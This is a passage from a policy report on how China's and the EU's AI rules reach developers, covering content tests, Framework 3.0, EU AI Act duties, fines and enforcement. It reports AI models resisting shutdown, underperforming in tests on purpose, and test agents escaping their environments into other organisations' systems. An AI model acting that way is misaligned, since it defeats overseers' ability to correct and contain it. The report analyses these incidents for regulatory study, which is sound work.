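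5. Update the questions every month, and test again after any important change to the model.

Developers had been working to an earlier version since February 2024, when TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard. The Georgetown University centre that translated it was unsure whether officials could enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

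Labelling rules came into force in September 2025. Before launch, a developer has to build in a visible label for AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations, and *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) names labelling as one of the main reasons enforcement increased that year.

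The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, concluded that the amended law was mainly a policy signal and gave AI developers no new binding obligations.

Later rules deal with particular products and harms. Since July 2026, companies may not offer AI partners to minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, so the maker of a companion app needs some way to identify minors before launch. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on liability for deepfakes, cloned voices and false statements by AI. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes them as guidance under existing law. The articles matter when someone who has been harmed sues, and they add no test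 before launch.

### Very little of this concerns catastrophe

Of the 31 risks in the national standard, eight come under "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are not on the list. An official could perhaps classify instructions for a weapon as "endangering national security", but the standard does not require developers to test for any of these three risks.

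The pass mark would be far too low for such risks anyway. Suppose a model refused 90 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and each attempt had an independent chance of success. Somebody who tried ten times would get help with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

One bad answer in ten may be tolerable if the worst outcome is an insult, but not if it is an epidemic. Tests for catastrophic risk also have to measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and questions about forbidden topics don't measure that.

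The Chinese government does discuss these dangers at length, but in non-binding documents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reports of models that refused to shut down, deliberately underperformed in tests, and broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. It warns that self-improving AI could develop in ways people can neither foresee nor control, and calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks. It also makes AI innovation the first priority. The previous version had already covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, and was not binding either.

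Framework 3.0 is voluntary guidance, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A Chinese company has more reason to follow a hint from the CAC than an American company has to follow a white paper. But the Chinese company can't know which hints the CAC will act on, and a competitor may guess differently.

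In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and protect them from attack. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on how far Moonshot's Kimi would help with cyber offence. These measures are encouraging, but a company can drop them if a competitor gets ahead. China may need a binding floor more than the United States does because it has more companies in close competition. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies at the American frontier and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models.

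China has written the dangers into frameworks but left them out of its laws. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the 2025 version, described a government that had become much more cautious about binding AI rules and a CAC that kept its influence by updating the framework each year. Fear of falling behind the United States could explain this, which would fit the prediction that foreign rivalry lowers the safety floor. The rules China has added since 2023 mostly take developers little time, while tests for dangerous abilities could take a lot. Another possible explanation is that officials don't think the danger is close. In a report covered by AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

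If officials changed their minds, they could move quickly. The CAC can already keep a chatbot off the market until it passes a test, the power Amodei wants the American government to have. AI Safety in China reported in early 2026 that a state-backed testing body had also added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. But the law doesn't require developers to pass such tests.

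### Which models the rules cover

The Interim Measures apply based on where a service is offered. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

| What the developer does | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Offers a chatbot to the mainland public | Yes |
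| Offers the mainland public a service through a programming interface (API) | Yes, since Article 22 counts this as providing a service |
| Uses a model only inside the company | No |
| Offers a model only to customers abroad | No |
| Publishes a model's weights for anyone to download | Not clearly, though anyone who uses them to run a public service on the mainland has to comply |
| Runs a service abroad that people on the mainland can reach | Yes, and Article 20 lets the CAC have it blocked |

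The exemption for internal use matters most for loss of control. A company could train a very capable model and use it for AI research without ever having to file with the CAC, as long as the public didn't use it. China's rules on ethics review come closer to covering this. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, the kinds of development they single out include highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that involve safety or health risks. An ethics review could catch some dangerous projects, but it doesn't test what the finished model can do.

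The Measures do little for customers abroad directly, but they may benefit them by accident, because the national standard applies the 90 percent pass mark to the model's own output, before any separate filter has processed it. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter alone and has to train some of the required behaviour into the model. That training stays in the weights when somebody in Brazil or Germany downloads them. This is the spread Bradford's theory predicts for products that are expensive to split by market. Unfortunately, the behaviour that spreads this way is mostly reluctance to discuss Chinese politics. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users of open models can remove or weaken the safety training, and that a developer cannot update every copy.

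China may soon regulate AI exports more closely. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 are in AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

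This would be the nearest thing China has to a binding rule on dangerous abilities, but a developer could still build a model that writes malicious code and use it at home. The draft covers overseas deployment of restricted models but excludes API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so a foreigner might still be able to use a model that the developer could not hand over. The draft seems designed mainly to keep valuable technology in China. On the separate question of open weights, the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may eventually regulate them according to risk.

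China's experience is also some evidence that a country can require testing before release without falling out of the AI race. Chinese developers have had to test and file their public chatbots since 2023, and they narrowed the American lead during the same years. They might have narrowed it faster without the rules, and borrowing from American models helped them. The most likely explanation for why the rules weren't ruinous is that a company can keep training its next model while it waits for officials to approve the last one.

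### What the CAC investigated in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude by passing their own customers' requests to it. The CAC summoned all seven. It soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

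The CAC was probably more concerned about data being sent abroad than about the copying, since it did not start with Alibaba. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's report, while Moonshot and DeepSeek together had about 35 million, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). But the report's examples from Moonshot and DeepSeek were much more embarrassing to Beijing. Some of the requests came from real users who did not know that their words were going to an American company, and some concerned military sites, according to ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026). Chinese officials wanted to know how the information had reached Claude and whether the companies had broken the law on sending data abroad.

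That is consistent with China's existing rules. The Interim Measures forbid providers from illegally passing users' input to others, and Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law among the binding laws for AI companies. On 22 September the investigation was still open and no penalty had been decided. Neither report mentions questions about whether the two companies' models were dangerous.

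Some people doubt that Chinese regulators can restrain the country's AI developers at all. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that regulators in a one-party state cannot enforce rules that are inconvenient for powerful officials and the businesses they support. The investigation counts against a simple version of this view, since the CAC questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI companies. But every powerful official wants to stop leaks of military information. Delaying a leading Chinese model for three months because of a danger that might never materialise would be a much harder test for the CAC.

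### Why neither country can use its market as a lever

China can't put much pressure on the leading American developers by setting conditions on market access, because they have hardly any AI sales in mainland China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots there. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China. Chinese developers had to use deception to get access to Claude, and Anthropic reported 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days of Moonshot's campaign.

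An American company that wanted to enter the Chinese market would have to file its service and pass the content test with a model that declines to harm China's "national image" but still answers questions about Chinese history. It would also have to follow the rules on foreign investment and get any permits required by other laws. It could avoid much of this by using a Chinese model, as Apple chose to do for iPhones sold in China. Alibaba's chairman confirmed that choice in February 2025. Apple's Chinese customers then get a product built to Chinese rules, but those rules don't carry over to the different product it sells elsewhere.

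The American government has also restricted AI across its borders. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry protested, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Washington has also wavered over whether to let foreigners use the best American models. A trade digest from Shenzhen's city government, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), reported in June that the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two AI models. By early July the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, 深圳市商务发展促进中心 reported.

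Even in markets as large as China and the United States, regulators have no commercial leverage over a company that has left or that the government has shut out. If China added a strict biological weapons test to its filing procedure, OpenAI would have no commercial reason to take it. An American safety floor based on sales would give regulators more leverage over Chinese developers, because their models have users in the United States, but each new US ban leaves those developers with fewer American customers to lose.

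### Does restraint in one country help safety advocates in the other?

Even without market access, a safety floor could influence the other country by example. If the United States made its developers test for dangerous abilities and delay models that failed, Chinese officials who worry about AI could point out that even the leading country thought the danger real enough to justify slowing its own developers. Their opponents could reply that this was China's chance to overtake the United States.

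Chinese officials follow American discussions of AI risk. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an article in The Straits Times, reports that when researchers at Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI could escape human control, they drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. In July, President Xi Jinping had already called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, traces Chinese interest in global AI governance back to at least 2017. MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, so its memo can't show how typical they are, but it does show that Chinese leaders were willing to discuss the problem without an American floor.

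The Associated Press observed in September that China and the United States kept racing to build more powerful AI models even as they voiced concern about them. Their new official dialogue on AI began awkwardly. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of a summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

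American warnings also reach China together with American attempts to hold it back. The interviewer who questioned Wen about Framework 3.0 mentioned American executives' calls to slow down, and added that the same executives described a Chinese lead in AI as a risk to American national security. Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that export controls and company blacklists are now the main Chinese grievance. Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Anthropic has asked for both caution and tighter chip controls in the same year, and a Chinese official who hears both requests may reasonably wonder which the company wants more.

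A binding American floor ought to be more persuasive than a warning, because it would cost American companies money and take nothing from China. This argument from incentives can't be tested yet because the United States has no such floor.

There is little sign that Chinese regulation helped American supporters of a safety floor. China's filing rules were more than a year and a half old when OpenAI and Google warned the White House about Chinese competition in March 2025, and Cruz still argued that rules would hold America back. But this is a weak test of whether one country's rules can influence another's, because requiring Chinese chatbots to respect socialist core values gives an American senator no reason to feel reassured. A Chinese law that made developers test their models for biological weapons risks, and let American experts see how, would be much harder to dismiss.

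The opposite fear, that China would take advantage of American restraint, is no better supported. None of the Chinese officials quoted here proposed speeding up because Americans might slow down, but they would be unlikely to say so publicly if they planned to. The best evidence may come from Chinese legislation. Chinese experts were circulating draft AI laws in October 2026, and if the United States adopted a floor while those drafts were still open, observers could see whether the next version added or removed duties on catastrophic risk.

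## How the EU AI Act reaches developers outside Europe

The EU AI Act covers anyone who offers a model in Europe, wherever they are based. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a European safety floor that covered only companies based in Europe would have little effect on the AI race. The Act's wider reach gives the EU far more influence over American developers than China has, because American companies want European customers.

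The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for high-risk uses won't start until December 2027 at the earliest, but its rules for the most capable models already apply. Suppose Firm C, the foreign developer from the earlier example, wants to sell in Europe but has no office there.

### When a model is on the European market

The Act distinguishes between AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The duties that deal with catastrophe fall on model developers. Under Article 2, a developer outside the EU has these duties if it places its model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anybody pays.

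In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines with examples of how a developer can come under the Act. A developer could offer its model in the EU by selling access through a programming interface, putting the weights in a public library for download, or building the model into an app or a web chatbot. Any of these is enough, wherever the developer trained the model.

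The Act's clause about output used in the EU could apply much more widely. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, points out that a single piece of AI content made in India and shared on European social media could in theory be enough for the Act to apply. The Commission wrote in its guidelines on labelling that incidental or unforeseeable use should not by itself trigger the duties.

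But the clause about output applies only to AI systems, not to models. If C keeps its model off the European market and a German newspaper prints something the model wrote, C doesn't have to test the model for biological weapons risks. The duties that matter most to a safety floor are therefore conditions for entering the European market, and C can avoid them by staying out of it.

### What C has to do

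The heaviest duties depend on how much computation went into the model. A common estimate, which also appears in the Commission's guidelines, is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. If C's model uses 100 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a "model with systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. C then has two weeks to notify the Commission, though it may argue that its model is an exception.

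| Duty | Article | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Document training and testing for officials, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do | 53 | All general-purpose models |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | 53 | All general-purpose models |
| Appoint a representative in the EU before launch | 54 | General-purpose models from developers outside the EU |
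| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | 55 | Models with systemic risk |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | 55 | Models with systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | 55 | Models with systemic risk |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | 55 | Models with systemic risk |

Developers of open-source models escape some of the paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk.

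The representative gives European officials a contact within the EU. C signs a written mandate with a person or company there, who checks that the documents exist and keeps copies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the mandate must let officials deal with the representative as well as, or instead of, C. A representative who has reason to think C is breaking the rules must end the mandate and tell the Commission why. This duty is a useful safeguard, but C pays the representative, who may therefore be reluctant to report it.

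The Article 55 duties are much closer to Amodei's proposal than China's content tests are. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. But nobody has to approve C's model before it goes on sale. C runs the tests, reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders in which three nonprofits complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

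So the Act probably delays a launch by much less than the three months in the earlier illustration. It also does less to reduce rivalry, because a developer that takes its tests seriously cannot be sure that its competitors do the same.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into detailed commitments, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show by other means that it does.

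The Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers was on the list.

Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Zhang Ying (2026) wrote on the Chinese website Huxiu that the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among them. A developer can obey the law without signing, so its absence from either list is weak evidence of carelessness. But not signing leaves officials with fewer specific promises to hold the company to.

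The benefit of signing the Code is also unclear. Slaughter and May note that the Commission lets companies rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but that by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. They expect signatories to get some goodwill and a few ready-made defences.

### Models that slip under the threshold

The 10²⁵ threshold is a crude way of finding dangerous models. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, so the model behind the American panic of January 2025 was not presumed to have systemic risk. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that DeepSeek's rise had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

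Distillation makes the problem worse. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines say that a developer need not count the computing power used to train the teacher model towards the student's total. A leader that uses enough computing power to make its own discoveries goes over the threshold, while a follower that trains on the leader's outputs may stay under it with a model nearly as good. This gap weakens a safety floor that is meant to treat rivals alike.

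The Commission can partly close this gap by designating a smaller model as having systemic risk, for instance because of its capabilities or the number of businesses that use it. But officials would first have to notice the model, and a developer working quickly could release several more before they decided whether to designate it.

### Powers and fines

The AI Office is the Commission body that enforces these rules. Developers have owed the duties since August 2025 for new models, but the office could not punish anyone until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers by article:

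| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, and require the developer to give access to it |
| 93 | Order the developer to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| 101 | Fine the developer |

Stan (2026) confirms in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters. The Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

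Orrick (2024), another law firm, pointed out that the Act, unlike the EU's laws on large online platforms, generally gives the Commission no direct power to inspect premises or interview staff. The office therefore has to work from what C sends it and from its own tests of the model.

The largest possible fine is

3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million, whichever is higher

Suppose that A, the leading developer, has a turnover of €20 billion, of which €4 billion comes from Europe. Its maximum fine is 3% of its total turnover, or €600 million. Suppose also that C, a much smaller developer, has a turnover of €40 million, of which €500,000 comes from Europe. Three percent of C's turnover is €1.2 million, so the €15 million limit applies instead. That is more than a third of C's total annual turnover and thirty times its European turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500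 million.

The Commission would struggle to collect C's fine, even though the fine looks ruinous. Leaving Europe would cost C only half a million euros a year, but it would cost A more.

Even for A, the threat of a withdrawal order may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. If proper safety work delayed a worldwide release by three months and cost A €1 billion in sales, A would lose less by skipping the work and paying the maximum fine. If A thought it had a one in four chance of being caught, the expected fine would be only €150 million. Under a withdrawal order, A would lose €4 billion a year for as long as the order lasted. The Act therefore puts the most pressure on developers with large European sales, mainly through the threat of stopping those sales.

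### How a developer might avoid the Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for behaviour that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Their example is seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals instead, which gave the plants similar qualities but kept them outside the rules. A student model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations is a fairly close equivalent.

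Training an AI system abroad does not avoid the Act, and neither does running it abroad if its output is intended for use in the EU. Without this rule, a European company could escape the Act by sending its data to a contractor abroad, having a foreign AI system process it there, and receiving only the output. Recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes almost exactly this arrangement and explains that the rule is meant to prevent circumvention.

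Recital 22 helps much less with the race. It concerns AI systems and their output rather than models, and a recital can guide how courts read a law but can't add a duty that the articles leave out. If C develops a dangerous model abroad and sells it only in Asia, the rules on models don't apply to C, so it has nothing to circumvent.

C could also try to make another company the "provider", the Act's term for the company that owes most of the duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, if C clearly excludes the EU when it distributes its model, and a start-up in Lyon still builds the model into a product for Europeans, the start-up becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document the training and assess the risks of a model it didn't make, so a sensible start-up would choose another supplier. Slaughter and May warn that, judging by other guidance on the Act, a line in the terms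 of use may not be enough to keep a developer outside the Act's scope.

The guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. C's model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a partner could use nearly 4 × 10²⁴ more to modify it, which is more than DeepSeek used for all of V3, and still legally be an ordinary customer.

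A large company might sell through a small subsidiary and argue that the maximum fine should be based on 3 percent of the subsidiary's turnover alone. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, this could reduce the maximum fine from €600 million to €15 million. The Commission probably would not accept this argument, and it could still withdraw the model from the EU market.

The Act also exempts scientific research. Yew and colleagues note that Japan used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. An AI company could similarly describe a commercial model as a research project, at least until it wanted to sell the model.

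In 2025 Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies using such tricks to avoid the Act, which was still very new. They cite an estimate that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. That might tempt a small company to avoid the Act, but it is trivial for one that trains frontier models. A large developer has more reason to worry about delay and about what officials might find. The simplest way for it to avoid the Act is to launch in Europe late or not at all.

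### The first requests, and who received them

The AI Office began with persuasion. In March 2026 one of its officials said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests.

More than 30 companies received requests for information from the EU's AI Office. The office asked all of them about copyright and training data, but only some about safety, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that some companies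 received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. It describes the AI Office's approach as very cooperative until those requests, when the office began to expect companies to have their documents and representatives ready. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter a good deal when officials can't interview staff themselves.

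It is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer received or answered an information request. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not responding.

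When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about privacy in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found the answer inadequate and banned the service, the first Western regulator to do so, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*. The case involved a different law and regulator from the AI Act's, but it shows how a foreign developer with few European assets may behave, and that blocking the service may be all a regulator can do in response.

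The AI Office is also small. It had 140 staff before the new powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, roughly one for each company that received a request. The EU's cybersecurity agency helps, and by September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Critics were still unhappy with the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

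### Does the Act cover a model before anyone sells it?

Several times in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to "get their house in order", and mentioned that the EU could even recall models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a report that the Act required about an incident in May.

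In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers immediately disagreed about whether the Office had any power to investigate.

The case against the Commission starts from Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to these activities. In Scannell's view, it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put into service an agent that escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the interview. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around when a product reaches the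 market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing.

The Commission says publicly that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The wording of Article 55 gives this position some support, since it requires developers to address risks that may come from a model's development. A duty to assess those risks would serve little purpose if it began only after development had finished.

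A Commission official took a narrower line, telling Euronews anonymously that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. One of the organisations that the agents broke into, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has customers in the EU. Article 2's exception for testing in real-world conditions might help the Commission, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets out to do, and an accidental escape fits that definition badly.

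The Commission probably has the better argument about models that a company later sells. Once a model is on the market, officials can reasonably ask how the developer assessed its risks during training, so a developer that plans to sell has to assess them as it trains the model. Scannell's reading is stronger for models that a company never sells. Recital 97 supports this reading because it excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that helps design the next commercial model is "essential" to it.

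The answer matters a great deal for a sales-based floor because developers compete partly by using their newest models for AI research, often before the public has heard of them. On Scannell's reading, A could train a model, let it write code for its successor, and have no obligations to the AI Office until one of them went on sale in Europe. The Act would then hardly slow research, so A would have little reason to fear losing its lead to C. But the Act would also do nothing about a model that escapes from the laboratory or is stolen before launch. China's rules have the same gap because they exempt a company's internal use.

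On the Commission's reading, A and C would both have to control the risks of models still in development if they intended to sell them in Europe. A European floor would then affect how companies in California and Hangzhou do their research. That is remarkable reach for a product law, but it depends on the developer's plans. An analysis of Anthropic's Mythos, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, found that the Act gave the AI Office a basis for seeking oversight if Anthropic planned to release the model in the EU. A company that wants to avoid oversight can say, truthfully or not, that it has no such plan.

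The remedies are also a poor fit for an unreleased model, which the Commission can't withdraw from the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the model and was now using a different one. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixed the safety problem. That would directly limit how a laboratory works, and the developer would certainly challenge it in court.

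In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

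## Whether companies and governments elsewhere have adopted EU rules

The AI Act gives European officials authority over models that developers sell in Europe, and perhaps over models they plan to sell there. It would do much more to reduce racing if developers followed the same rules everywhere, or if other governments adopted them as law. So far, leading developers had already begun most of the safety work in the Act before the Act required it, and very few governments have copied the duties that matter for racing.

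### What researchers expected in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote while the Act was still a proposal, and tentatively expected both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of it. They were most confident about "high-risk" AI, the Act's term for systems used where mistakes can do serious harm, which made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the European AI market. They thought companies would probably sell EU-compliant medical devices in other countries too, along with some software for managing workers or doing legal work. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and government systems because those markets are more regional.

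Their main reason was the cost of "early forking", which means changing something basic at the start of a product's development and then maintaining two versions. A company that has to train a hiring tool on better data for Europe may find it cheaper to sell that tool everywhere than to train a worse one for Brazil. Developers of foundation models (an older name for general-purpose models) might also build them to satisfy EU rules by default, so that customers could use them in European products.

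Siegmann and Anderljung expected that governments of countries that trade heavily with the EU would be the most likely to copy the Act. They thought China was more likely to do so than the United States because China had already borrowed from many EU laws.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the same year, predicted a more limited effect. Running a separate production line for Europe would be expensive for a manufacturer of medical devices or robot arms, but software is much easier to vary. LinkedIn would probably follow EU rules worldwide because its job recommendations draw on one connected network of users. A company that builds separate hiring models for each country could meet the EU requirements only for its European models. Notices telling website visitors that they are talking to a chatbot would spread almost everywhere because they are trivial to add, but they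 would change very little.

Most of these forecasts can't be tested yet. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so companies have no legal reason to meet them even in Europe, and the chatbot notice became compulsory only in August 2026. The duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones that matter for racing, do apply, but neither forecast covered them in much detail.

### Which duties are hard to confine to Europe

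A developer sells its European version everywhere or makes a second one, depending on what the duty requires. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the duty requires | Cost of treating other markets differently | Cost of treating them like Europe | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data | €300 million for another training run | €40 million in lost sales | One version |
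| Train the finished model to refuse more requests | €3 million | €5 million in lost sales | Two versions |
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | €50,000 | Almost nothing | One version |
| Wait a month for test results before launch | Almost nothing | €100 million in delayed sales | Launch elsewhere first |

A developer that wanted two versions of a model with different training data would have to pay for the most expensive part of the work twice, because the choice of data affects every later step. Refusal training comes at the end, so the developer can copy the model and train each copy differently. Many developers would still sell one version, since few customers will pay extra for a model that helps with dangerous requests.

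A duty to wait for test results before release is the easiest to confine to Europe and the most likely to make a developer lose its lead. If the tests find a problem, the developer can fix it for everyone, but customers elsewhere will already have used the flawed model for a month.

Researchers disagree about how much of the Act is like the first row and how much is like the last. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes both sides. Christoph argues that companies can limit compliance to the EU more easily with AI rules than they could with privacy rules. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply with EU privacy law, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full paperwork. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice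 apply to the model itself, so signatories will find it cheaper to follow them worldwide.

Each argument seems right, but about different duties. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models if the rules start to require changes to the model. Developers can now meet many of the Act's duties through tests, reports and security measures, without changing the model.

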